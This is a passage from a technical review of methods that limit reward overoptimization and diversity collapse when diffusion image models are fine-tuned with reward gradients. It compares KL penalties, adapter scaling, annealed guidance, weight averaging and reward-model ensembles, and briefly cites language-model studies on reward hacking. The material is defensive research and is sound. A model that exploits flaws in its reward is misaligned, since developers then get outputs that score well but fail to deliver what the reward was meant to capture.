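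The penalty weights in these experiments suggest that the tilted distribution explains little of the diversity. Kang and colleagues average SQDF's KL term over the $d = 16{,}384$ numbers in the sampler's array. Lee and colleagues point out that SQDF's reported weight $\alpha$ therefore corresponds to a true $\lambda$ of $2\alpha/d$. For the aesthetic score, $\alpha = 2$, which gives $\lambda = 0.00024$. Residual ∇-DB used values between 0.0001 and 0.0002.

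With weights this small, if two kinds of image are equally common in the base model and one scores 0.01 higher, the tilted model would produce the higher-scoring kind $e^{41}$ times as often. A model that reached this target would produce almost nothing but the highest-scoring kind of image. The models in these experiments kept much of their variety, so they must have been far from the target.

One likely reason is that plug-in gradients cannot move probability between separate kinds of image. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a base distribution with two equal, well-separated clusters and a reward that is higher by $R$ throughout one of them. Exact tilting samples from the better cluster with probability $1/(1+e^{-R/\lambda})$, but plug-in guidance does so only half the time, because the reward has no slope within either cluster. They treat this as a failure and fix it by generating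 several images and keeping the best, but the failure is useful for limiting diversity collapse.

The damping probably helps too. SQDF applies its KL penalty at every step but discounts the reward, so the penalty is about 175 times stronger relative to the reward at the first step than at the last. This is close to what Jena and colleagues recommended. It would also explain why removing the discount did so much damage.

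Heavy damping hurts performance when the reward is about content. Lee and colleagues note that earlier tests of these methods mostly used aesthetic rewards or undemanding prompts. When they trained VGG-Flow and residual ∇-DB on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's more demanding prompts, performance fell sharply. They then replaced the gradient at the one-call guess with the gradient at the finished image and damped the early steps less. The reward rose much faster, with a similar trade-off between reward and drift and no worse diversity at a given reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

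## What do weight penalties and adapter scaling do?

Researchers can limit how far the model's weights move from the base model's, rather than how far its predictions move, as a KL penalty does. They can train only low-rank adapter matrices (LoRA), apply weight decay to those matrices during training, or scale them down afterwards. LoRA's rank limit does not prevent collapse, and weight decay at the strength DRaFT used has little effect. Scaling the adapter down works better and needs no retraining, but it shrinks good and bad changes alike. Using the fine-tuned weights mainly in the late sampling steps usually keeps more diversity for the same reward.

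### The rank limit

LoRA adds a product $BA$ to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$. If $B$ has $r$ columns, the product has rank at most $r$, so it can change the layer's output in at most $r$ directions. For a 1,280 × 1,280 layer, a common size in Stable Diffusion, a rank-8 adapter has 20,480 parameters, compared with 1.6 million in $W_0$. Clark and colleagues used rank 8 in their small experiments and rank 32 in the large ones. They adapted only the feedforward layers and the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network.

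An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can move a layer's output in, but not how far. Even a rank-1 adapter can push the output a long way in one direction for every image, which may be nearly enough to give all images the same look. Improving each prompt's image in its own way probably takes more directions. So there is little reason to expect a low rank to prevent diversity collapse, and it might even encourage it.

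Collapse is common with LoRA. DRaFT's animal pictures all came to look alike with a rank-8 adapter. AlignProp trained only 800,000 parameters, but its model still collapsed under full backpropagation. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) rewarded SANA-Sprint, a model that can generate an image in one step, for producing red pixels. With a rank-128 adapter, the model collapsed to pure red images after a few updates, and they had to lower the learning rate to observe any intermediate stages.

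In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that LoRA raised the reward faster than training all the weights. After 100 epochs on HPSv2, the reward had risen from 2.74 to 3.30 with LoRA and to 3.09 with full training. But the paper gives a single learning rate of 0.001 for its experiments, which is very high for updating every weight of a pretrained network, so the full model may have trained badly. The comparison also covers only the proxy reward, so it does not show which model had the better images at a given reward.

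Training all the weights can also lead to overoptimization. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes fine-tuning a full model on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT, using the 2,000 prompts on which the model scored worst. HPSv2 gave some poor images very high scores, so the developers used early stopping.

Eyring and colleagues trained SANA-Sprint at different ranks on a mixture of four reward models and tested it on GenEval. The untuned model scored 0.70. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.59 at rank 8, 0.65 at rank 16, 0.68 at rank 64 and 0.67 at rank 128, so the drop was largest at the lowest rank.

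The adapter's multiplier could explain part of this. LoRA implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank. Eyring and colleagues used a constant of 256 at rank 128, which gives a multiplier of 2. If they kept the same constant at rank 8, the multiplier would have been 32, and each update would have changed the model much more. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, tuning the optimizer separately for each rank, because researchers then cannot tell the effect of rank from the effect of tuning. Comparing ranks at equal reward would reduce both problems.

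Eyring and colleagues got better results with a stricter limit. Their own method freezes the generator completely and trains a second network to shift its starting noise, with a penalty of half the squared length of the shift, so every image is one that the base generator makes from some starting noise. GenEval rose to 0.75, compared with 0.67 after direct fine-tuning, and the average LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt fell only from 0.608 to 0.592. Some of the gain comes from the method's extra network call, since the base model scores 0.72 with two steps.

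### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every trained weight slightly at each update. In the usual implementations of AdamW, it multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the decay strength. With LoRA, this pulls the model back towards the base model, because the base weights are frozen and an adapter of zero leaves them unchanged. If all the weights were trainable, it would pull the pretrained weights towards zero.

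Clark and colleagues used $w = 0.1$ and found that it slightly improved results but was not critical. A short calculation suggests why. Their long runs had a learning rate of 0.0002 that fell during training, so 10,000 updates were worth about 1,900 at the full rate. Over such a run, decay multiplies a weight that was present from the start by

$$e^{-0.0002 \times 0.1 \times 1900} \approx 0.963$$

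Since $B$ and $A$ both shrink, their product shrinks to $0.963^2$, or 93% of its size. Anything the adapter learns later shrinks even less.

This decay also wouldn't stop the adapter from growing. When successive gradients agree, Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ per update, while decay removes $\eta w|\theta|$. The two balance when the weight's magnitude reaches $1/w = 10$, but at this learning rate a weight could move only about 0.38 in the whole run. For decay to halve $BA$ by the end of the run, $w$ would have to be about 0.9. A value that high might slow overoptimization, but nobody seems to have tried it with reward gradients.

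### Scaling the adapter after training

Adapter scaling replaces $W_0 + BA$ with $W_0 + sBA$ when the model generates images. Setting $s = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $s = 0$ gives the base model. Clark and colleagues found that the images change smoothly between the two. They used $s = 0.75$ to reduce overfitting to the reward in a model trained on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score together. Every value of $s$ uses the same training run, so trying another only requires generating new images. Jena and colleagues, by comparison, needed 32 GPU-hours for each new KL strength.

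Jena and colleagues also show that scaling can be equivalent to a penalty on the weights. Let $f(\theta)$ be minus the average reward, and let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning made, so that training ended at $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta$. Suppose that $\theta^*$ is a minimum of $f$ and that $f$ is convex around it. The gradient is then zero at $\theta^*$, which leaves

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta^*) + (\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

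where $H$ contains the curvature of $f$ in each direction, with the usual factor of one half absorbed. Now add a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the distance from the base, weighted by the same curvature:

$$\alpha\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

$$H(\theta - \theta^*) + \alpha H(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\Delta}{1+\alpha}$$

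Scaling the adapter by $s = 1/(1+\alpha)$ therefore gives the model that training with this penalty would have produced.

The same approximation predicts how much scaling down the adapter reduces the reward. At $\theta_{\text{base}} + s\Delta$, the reward is $(1-s)^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$ below its maximum. At $s = 0$, this shortfall is the whole gain from fine-tuning, so scaling keeps a fraction $1-(1-s)^2$ of the gain. A scale of 0.8 keeps 96% and a scale of 0.5 keeps 75%. The squared distance from the base falls to $s^2$ times its original value, and for small changes the KL divergence falls by roughly the same factor.

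These figures assume that training has converged. If the run stops while the reward is still rising, the gradient at $\theta^*$ is not zero and the equivalence fails. Suppose the reward is quadratic along the line from the base model to the fine-tuned model, and let $e$ be its slope at the fine-tuned end divided by its average slope along the line. Scaling by $s$ then keeps a share $(2-e)s - (1-e)s^2$ of the gain.

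| Scale $s$ | Equivalent $\alpha$ at convergence | Gain kept, converged ($e=0$) | Gain kept, still rising ($e=0.5$) | Gain kept, rising steadily ($e=1$) | Squared distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 96% | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 94% | 84% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Real runs usually stop before they converge. After 10,000 updates, DRaFT-1 was still behind the faster DRaFT-LV on HPSv2, so it had reward left to gain. Full convergence would also be undesirable, since the optimum without a penalty is a single image. The percentages also depend on the quadratic approximation holding all the way back to the base model, which local convexity near $\theta^*$ does not guarantee.

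Even where the assumptions hold, the penalty is a strange choice because it measures each change by its effect on the proxy reward. The penalty is zero for a change that spoils the images but leaves the proxy reward the same. Scaling does shrink such a change, but the penalized objective has the same value whatever the size of the change.

An ordinary penalty, $\alpha\|\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}\|^2$, keeps a share $h/(h+\alpha)$ of the change in a direction with curvature $h$, so it shrinks changes more where curvature is low. Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights equally far in two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty keeps 91% of the first change and 9% of the second. This preserves 98% of the reward gain with 42% of the squared distance. Scaling the adapter to the same squared distance requires $s = 0.65$ and preserves only 87% of the gain.

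Plain gradient descent also learns high-curvature directions first, so early stopping acts much like the ordinary penalty. By this measure, early stopping should beat adapter scaling, so the equivalence Jena and colleagues prove cannot explain why scaling did better in DRaFT's experiment.

### DRaFT's comparison of scaling, stopping and KL

Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 with a rank-32 adapter and used PickScore as the held-out reward. They compared three ways of giving up some HPSv2 score: multiplying the final adapter by a range of constants below 1 (adapter scaling), evaluating checkpoints from across the run (early stopping), and training several separate models with different KL penalty weights. When they plotted PickScore against HPSv2, adapter scaling was more effective than either alternative.

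The result is useful but narrow. HPSv2 and PickScore are closely related, so the test would miss any error they share. Clark and colleagues computed the KL penalty only on the last step's noise prediction, so a penalty on the whole chain might have worked better. The comparison also did not cover diversity.

One possible reason why scaling beat an earlier checkpoint is that the final adapter is less noisy. It combines gradients from 160,000 images, while an early checkpoint combines far fewer and so contains more random movement for the same amount of useful change. Scaling the final adapter shrinks the random movement and the useful change in the same proportion. If noise is the reason, scaling should have the largest advantage when batches are small, as DRaFT's were, but the experiment did not test this.

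Jena and colleagues found that neither adapter scaling nor the KL penalty was consistently better. Scaling tended to give a better trade-off between reward and diversity for models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty did better for those trained on HPSv2. They plotted the optimized reward against diversity rather than against a held-out reward, so their HPSv2 result does not directly contradict DRaFT's, which also came from training on HPSv2. Still, scaling's advantage depends on the reward and on what one measures.

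### Changing the mix during sampling

Adapter scaling weakens the fine-tuned model equally at every sampling step. Annealed importance guidance (AIG), the method of Jena and colleagues, instead moves from the base model to the fine-tuned one as sampling proceeds:

$$\epsilon_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

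The base model has all the weight at the start of sampling ($t = T$) and none at the end. With $p = 2$, which Jena and colleagues used for their sample images, the base model still has 75% of the weight halfway through, and the fine-tuned model has more than half only after 71% of the sampling chain. The image's layout therefore comes mostly from the base model, and its finishing details come mostly from the fine-tuned one.

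AIG's name comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of distributions from an easy one to a target. AIG's series is $p_{\text{base}}^{\gamma}\,p_\theta^{1-\gamma}$, which ends at the fine-tuned model's distribution. If the sampler reached each distribution in the series, its final images would be only as diverse as the fine-tuned model's. AIG keeps diversity because 25 sampling steps are too few for the later ones to undo the effects of the early ones.

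AIG runs both the base and fine-tuned networks at every step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for sampling. With LoRA, AIG doesn't need a second copy of the weights. If the adapter is small, scaling it by $1-\gamma(t)$ at each step should give nearly the same prediction with a single network call.

Jena and colleagues compared AIG with the KL penalty and adapter scaling on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, varying the strength of each method. They measured the optimized reward on the PartiPrompts and HPSv2 prompt sets, and diversity on 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts. With PickScore as the reward, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both generators. Adapter scaling came close on FID but had low recall and a larger difference in the spread of image features, especially on SDXL. With HPSv2 as the reward, AIG's lead was smaller.

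The diversity measures favour AIG somewhat, because they compare each model's images with the base model's, and AIG takes its layouts from the base model. The plot's other axis is the reward that training optimized, so a high position on the plot does not guarantee good images. On CLIP score, which none of the models were trained to optimize, AIG beat adapter scaling overall but did worse on prompts for photographs. Jena and colleagues attribute the worse photograph results to AIG preserving more of the fine-tuned model's cartoon-like style.

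In a user study of AIG, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each person saw nine AIG images beside nine from unregularized DRaFT and judged diversity, quality and fit to the prompt. Depending on the generator and reward, AIG received 77% to 87% of the votes for diversity. It also won on quality in all four settings, with results ranging from 32% against 23% to 58% against 18%, and the remaining votes were for no difference. Most votes on fit to the prompt were for no difference. Showing nine images at once makes a loss of diversity visible, but raters never compared AIG with adapter scaling or a KL penalty, so the study shows only that AIG is better than no safeguard.

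AIG works only if each layout that the base model produces has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues think this usually holds for style but may not for the number or position of objects. A fine-tuned model that learned to draw four clocks would have to use that skill in the early steps, where AIG relies on the base model, which lacks it.

### A sharper switch, and training for it

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version called combined generation. The base model runs the first part of a 40-step chain and the fine-tuned model runs the rest, so each step needs one model rather than two. But *ImageReFL* fine-tuned all the weights of the denoising network, so two full models had to be kept available.

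Models trained with ordinary ReFL needed many fine-tuned steps to produce good images, 30 out of 40 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that ReFL also trains the model to raise the reward in the early steps, even though its gradient covers only one late step, leaving less to gain in the late steps. DRaFT's experiments with switching the adapter on partway through sampling suggest the same.

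Their training method, ImageReFL, addresses this by starting from real photographs. It adds noise to a photograph up to an intermediate step, has the model finish denoising it, and sends the reward gradient back through one step, so the model has to improve a composition it did not generate. Because this alone overfitted severely, ImageReFL also adds the ordinary denoising loss and makes every fourth update a normal ReFL update. The resulting model needed only 10 fine-tuned steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 on SDXL.

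The table shows models trained on HPSv2.1. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt in the feature space of DINO, a vision network.

| Generator | Method | Fine-tuned steps (of 40) | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 40 | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | Gradual mix | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 |
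| SD 1.5 | ReFL, combined | 30 | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 10 | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 40 | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
| SDXL | ReFL with AIG | Gradual mix | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 |
| SDXL | ReFL, combined | 20 | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 5 | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 |

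On SDXL, combined generation lowered ReFL's HPSv2.1 score by 6% and raised diversity by 51%. ImageReward barely changed, while PickScore and the CLIP score rose. Both results use the same trained weights, so the switch itself must have caused the differences. Much of the lost HPSv2.1 score probably came from overoptimization.

The three SDXL methods that use the base model early also have nearly equal HPSv2.1 scores, so they are easy to compare. Combined generation matched AIG's diversity and scored better on all three held-out measures. ImageReFL had the highest PickScore and ImageReward but less diversity than either. Its higher quality may come from training on photographs and a denoising loss, which can improve a model by themselves. Sorokin and colleagues also tested AIG at only one setting, chosen to give it about the same diversity as ImageReFL.

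In the ImageReFL user study, 20 people cast 4,800 votes. ImageReFL beat ordinary ReFL on diversity in all four combinations of generator and reward, with 69% to 77% of the votes. It won on visual appeal in three of them, with 69% to 73%, but got 46% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

*MixGRPO* (2025) uses the reverse order to limit reward hacking in a sampling-based method. The fine-tuned model runs the first 80% of the steps and the original model finishes the image. Using the fine-tuned model for only the first 20% of the steps raised ImageReward from 1.089 to 1.372 and HPSv2.1 from 0.313 to 0.342, so a large part of what it had learned applied to the early steps.

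The two orders protect against different failures. Finishing with the base model can remove garish texture and other surface faults, but the fine-tuned model has already set the layout, so any collapse in composition remains. Starting with the base model preserves varied layouts, but the fine-tuned model still determines the texture. Starting with the base model seems the better default for reward gradients because diversity collapse is so common with them.

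### Averaging weights across rewards and runs

One can also average two fine-tuned models instead of averaging one with the base model. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one adapter on the aesthetic score and another on how well images compress, then averaged the two.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on compressibility | 5.32 | 8.32 | 6.82 |
| Average of the two adapters | 6.61 | 7.92 | 7.27 |
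| Trained on the aesthetic score | 7.13 | 5.57 | 6.35 |

The averaged model kept 71% of the difference between the two models on the aesthetic score and 85% on compressibility. The quadratic approximation predicts 75% for each, because the midpoint falls short of the better model's score by a quarter as much as the other model does. If both rewards also had the same curvature, the midpoint would be the model that maximizes their average.

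Averaging two adapters trained on different reward models could slow overoptimization because it preserves what both adapters learned and halves what only one learned. The average keeps quality improvements that both reward models favor, along with any quirks they share, but only half of each quirk specific to one model. Clark and colleagues mixed adapters trained on PickScore and HPSv2, and the images were both more saturated and more detailed than the base model's. However, they allowed each adapter a weight of up to 1, and when both weights are 1, mixing adds the two sets of quirks instead of halving them.

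*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* provides more recent evidence, using reinforcement learning. An audit of 205 failures of the best first-stage model found that it repeatedly added unrequested text and produced photorealistic images when the prompt asked for another style. A second stage of training added a reward to discourage these faults, and the resulting model performed about as well overall as the first-stage model.

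Averaging the weights of the two models produced a better model than either. When training used the preference model Arena RM, the win rate judged by Gemini rose from 64.2% for the first-stage model to 66.0% for the average. When training used PickScore, it rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. The average can beat both models if quality peaks somewhere between them, for instance because each has overshot in a different direction. It is an open question whether averaging helps as much after training with reward gradients.

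Weight averaging still requires choosing the averaging coefficients. Developers of image generators often keep a running average of the model's weights during pretraining, but changing the average's decay rate means training again. Later work stores checkpoints and searches for the best average afterwards. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) replaces that search with reinforcement learning, using a reward that scores a set of images together. This reward can reflect a loss of diversity, and because the optimizer adjusts only a few coefficients, it is much less able to exploit the reward's errors.

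## Do reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties remove exploitable errors?

Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties remove some exploitable errors. Combining several reward models cancels or exposes errors on which they differ, but a generator can still exploit any error they all share. Even an error-free combined reward would not prevent diversity collapse, because its optimum is still a single image unless something else, such as a KL penalty, keeps the outputs spread out. The best results so far come from adding a reward that detects a fault the others miss, and from combining uncertainty estimates with a KL penalty.

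### What the gradient of a combined reward follows

Suppose $M$ reward models give an image the scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$. The simplest combination is the mean, $\bar r$, whose gradient is the average of the separate gradients:

$$\nabla \bar r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla r_i$$

A feature that raises only one model's score keeps $1/M$ of its original pull.

If the reward is the minimum of the ensemble's scores and model $j$ gives the lowest score, then $\nabla \min_i r_i = \nabla r_j$, and the other models have no influence until the image improves enough under model $j$ for another score to become the lowest. The scores also need comparable scales. PickScore values are often around 22 and HPSv2 values around 0.28, so the minimum of the raw scores would always be HPSv2.

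A third option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the scores and $\beta$ the penalty's strength. Then

$$\nabla(\bar r - \beta u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i\left[1 - \beta\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{u}\right]\nabla r_i$$

The penalty gives less weight to a model that scores the image above the ensemble average. If the score is more than $u/\beta$ above the average, the weight is negative and training pushes that model's score down. With two models, the weights are $(1-\beta)/2$ for the higher score and $(1+\beta)/2$ for the lower one, so $\beta = 1$ is equivalent to taking the minimum of the two scores.

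### Errors that the models share

Let an "image" have three features, each with a standard normal base distribution. Only $x_1$ is real quality. The other two are spurious, say colour saturation and fine texture. Two reward models score the image as

$$r_1 = x_1 + c\,x_2 + s\,x_3, \qquad r_2 = x_1 - c\,x_2 + s\,x_3$$

with $c$ and $s$ positive. Their disagreement is $u = c|x_2|$.

| Reward | Value | Pull on $x_1$ | Pull on $x_2$ | Pull on $x_3$ |
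|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | $x_1 + cx_2 + sx_3$ | 1 | $c$ | $s$ |
| Mean | $x_1 + sx_3$ | 1 | 0 | $s$ |
| Minimum | $x_1 + sx_3 - c\lvert x_2\rvert$ | 1 | $c$, towards zero | $s$ |
| Mean minus $\beta u$ | $x_1 + sx_3 - \beta c\lvert x_2\rvert$ | 1 | $\beta c$, towards zero | $s$ |

Averaging cancels the error in $x_2$, and the two pessimistic rewards push $x_2$ back to zero. None of the three limits $x_3$, because $x_3$ raises both scores equally. It therefore never contributes to their disagreement, and no value of $\beta$ stops the gradient from increasing it.

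Suppose true quality is $x_1 - x_2^2/4 - x_3^2/4$, with $c = s = 1$, and we train with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. Let $m = 1/\lambda$. Training on the first model alone changes average quality by $m - m^2/2$, which peaks at 0.5 and becomes negative once $m$ exceeds 2. Training on the mean changes it by $m - m^2/4$, which peaks at 1 and stays positive until $m$ reaches 4. Averaging therefore doubles the maximum gain in quality and delays the decline, but doesn't prevent it.

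Two errors rarely cancel exactly. If each of $M$ models instead has its own spurious feature with weight 1, plus the shared one, the peak is $1/(1 + 1/M)$. This is 0.67 for two models and 0.8 for four, and it stays below 1 for any number of models.

Penalizing disagreement can also reduce variety. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the penalty shrinks the standard deviation of $x_2$ from 1 to 0.50, while averaging leaves it at 1. The generator loses much of its normal range of saturation only because the reward models disagree about it.

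Two 2023 papers tested reward-model ensembles on language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) found that taking the minimum of the members' reward scores, or penalizing their variance, greatly reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members often made the same errors. In that study, ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in their fine-tuning.

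This is a problem for image rewards because many of them start from CLIP. Training on different data does not guarantee different errors either. On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images that Hong and colleagues collected, two dedicated image-quality models, MANIQA and DeQA, scored the clean image higher in only 39% and 51% of pairs, respectively. An object detector, Grounding DINO, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. An ensemble of such models could give similar scores to an image with an extra limb.

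### Dropout and a reward for variety

Clark and colleagues tried two changes to the reward to stop their animal pictures from converging. The first, dropout in the aesthetic predictor, failed even at a rate of 0.95.

Jena and colleagues explain the failure with their lemma on inevitable collapse, since dropout only defines another reward to maximize. In a purely linear network, dropout would not even change the average reward, because standard dropout scales up the remaining units to compensate for the missing ones. Training would then follow the original gradient with added noise.

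The argument also applies to the mean, the minimum and the mean minus $\beta u$. Each gives every image a fixed score, so each can change which image scores highest, but the optimum is still a single image.

Clark and colleagues' second attempt was a reward for variety, which avoids the lemma because each image's score depends on the other images. Comparing every pair in a batch of $B$ images would take $B(B-1)/2$ distances, so they compared each image with the one in the same position in the reversed batch, which takes $B/2$. Their small experiments used batches of four, which gives two distances per update. They tried Euclidean distance and LPIPS, but neither was satisfactory, and LPIPS led to the overly stylized images mentioned earlier.

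There are two likely reasons. First, with 45 prompts and four images, most pairs come from different prompts, so the term mainly rewards making cats look different from horses rather than from other cats. Second, LPIPS is a neural network whose gradient the generator can exploit, and exaggerating style may be an easy way to increase the distance.

GARDO had more success with a diversity reward, but it used sampling-based training. For each prompt, it generates 24 images and measures each one's distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision network. It multiplies the image's advantage $A_i$ by $d_i$ only if $A_i$ is positive, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. This also avoids having to tune the size of a separate diversity bonus against the reward. In training on text rendering, the method raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60 and the held-out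 HPSv3 score from 9.22 to 9.75.

The same trick may not work with reward gradients. GRPO can shift probability towards the more isolated images in a group. Multiplying each image's reward gradient by $d_i$ would still move each image in the direction that increases its own reward, without pushing the images apart.

### Adding more rewards

Clark and colleagues also trained DRaFT-LV on a weighted sum of three rewards, with weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. The weights differ because the rewards' gradients have very different magnitudes. They chose the weights by looking at images from a few settings. At these weights, one point on the aesthetic scale counts as much as 0.025 on HPSv2.

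The run was twice as long as their other large runs, and it produced the model that added rich detail even to simple drawings. Mixing the three rewards would not correct this if they all favour detail, as with $x_3$ in the example.

Hong and colleagues studied more varied combinations of rewards, using sampling-based training on Janus-Pro. Besides HPSv2, they used Grounding DINO, which checks for the requested objects, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The generator exploited each reward differently. Training on HPSv2 oversaturated colours and worsened object placement. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with less realism and variety. Training on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but colours remained oversaturated. Distorted and duplicated objects appeared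 under every combination.

Their remedy was to use their detector of structural faults as an extra reward, called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure rewrites the question several times while the model's weights stay fixed. Each rewrite uses labelled images that the model got wrong with the previous wording. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

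The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. T2I-R1 is an earlier method that trains on HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model.

| Training rewards | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
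| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Combining rewards helped. On the large model, HPSv2 and Grounding DINO each reduced realism below the base model's level when used alone, but raised it when used together. However, HPSv2 with ArtifactReward, which targets artifacts that the other rewards don't detect, produced more realistic images than all four rewards of T2I-R1 together.

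ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic rating of the large HPSv2 model from 0.653 to 0.582, still above the base model's 0.553. The gain in realism may be somewhat inflated, because a vision-language model supplied both the reward and the rating. ArtifactReward also scored the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Sampling-based training did not obviously exploit these errors, but a reward gradient would let the generator exploit them more directly. In *Diffusion-DRF*, gradients from a vision-language model that answered questions about each video also eventually led to collapse.

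### Aiming at scores that the base model can reach

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (PG-OT) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP), backpropagating reward gradients through the last two sampling steps. Results deteriorated severely during training on weighted sums of the four rewards, as they did with single rewards.

PG-OT replaces the weighted sum with a set of targets for each prompt. It first generates 50 images per prompt and finds the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image matches or beats on all four scores. During training, it takes new images that fall short of the frontier and pairs them with frontier images. Optimal transport chooses the pairing by minimizing the total squared distance between their scores. If an image with scores $R_k(x)$ is paired with a target whose scores are $y_k$, training moves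 the image in the direction

$$\sum_k \left(y_k - R_k(x)\right)\nabla R_k(x)$$

In PG-OT, each reward's influence is proportional to how far its score falls short of the target and drops to zero at the target, whereas the weights in a weighted sum stay the same however high the scores get. As long as the targets come from images generated before training, PG-OT's objective does not favor pushing scores into a range the base model never reached.

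Capping each score was not enough by itself. Images from a simpler baseline, which trained each reward towards its own limit for the prompt, beat the base model's on both ICT and HP 28% of the time, compared with 48% for the full method.

The full method also drops reward models that cause visible collapse. This left ICT and HP, the two that best predict human choices. HPS predicted these choices correctly 73% of the time and CLIP 60%. PG-OT then takes new targets from the best images in the current batches. These targets can keep rising, which weakens the protection against extreme scores.

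If two images were equally likely to win each comparison and the four scores were independent, the first column below would be 25% and the next two would be 6.25%. PickScore was not a training reward. The last column comes from ten annotators.

| Model | Beats base on ICT and HP | Beats base on all four | Loses on all four | PickScore | Preferred PG-OT to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 22.74 | 76% |
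| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 22.77 | 61% |
| HPS only | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 22.69 | 74% |
| Weighted sum of four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 22.68 | 80% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | 22.82 | – |

Annotators preferred PG-OT to the model trained on the weighted sum of all four rewards about as often as they preferred PG-OT to the untuned base model. This suggests that training on the weighted sum barely improved quality, although the annotators did not compare that model with the base model directly. The model trained on HP alone came closer to PG-OT, so adding weaker reward models probably lowered quality overall.

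The unrounded preference rates are all multiples of 1/93, so each probably comes from 93 comparisons and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The first column favours PG-OT because it was trained on the ICT and HP rewards. The PickScore gain is small, and the main results do not measure diversity.

### Pessimism when no new labels are available

The disagreement penalty has a more formal version in Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Their method, BRAID, is for cases where a developer has a fixed set of rated examples and cannot collect more. It learns a reward $\hat r$ and an uncertainty estimate $g$, then uses reward gradients to maximize

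$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x) - g(x)\right] - \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\right)$$

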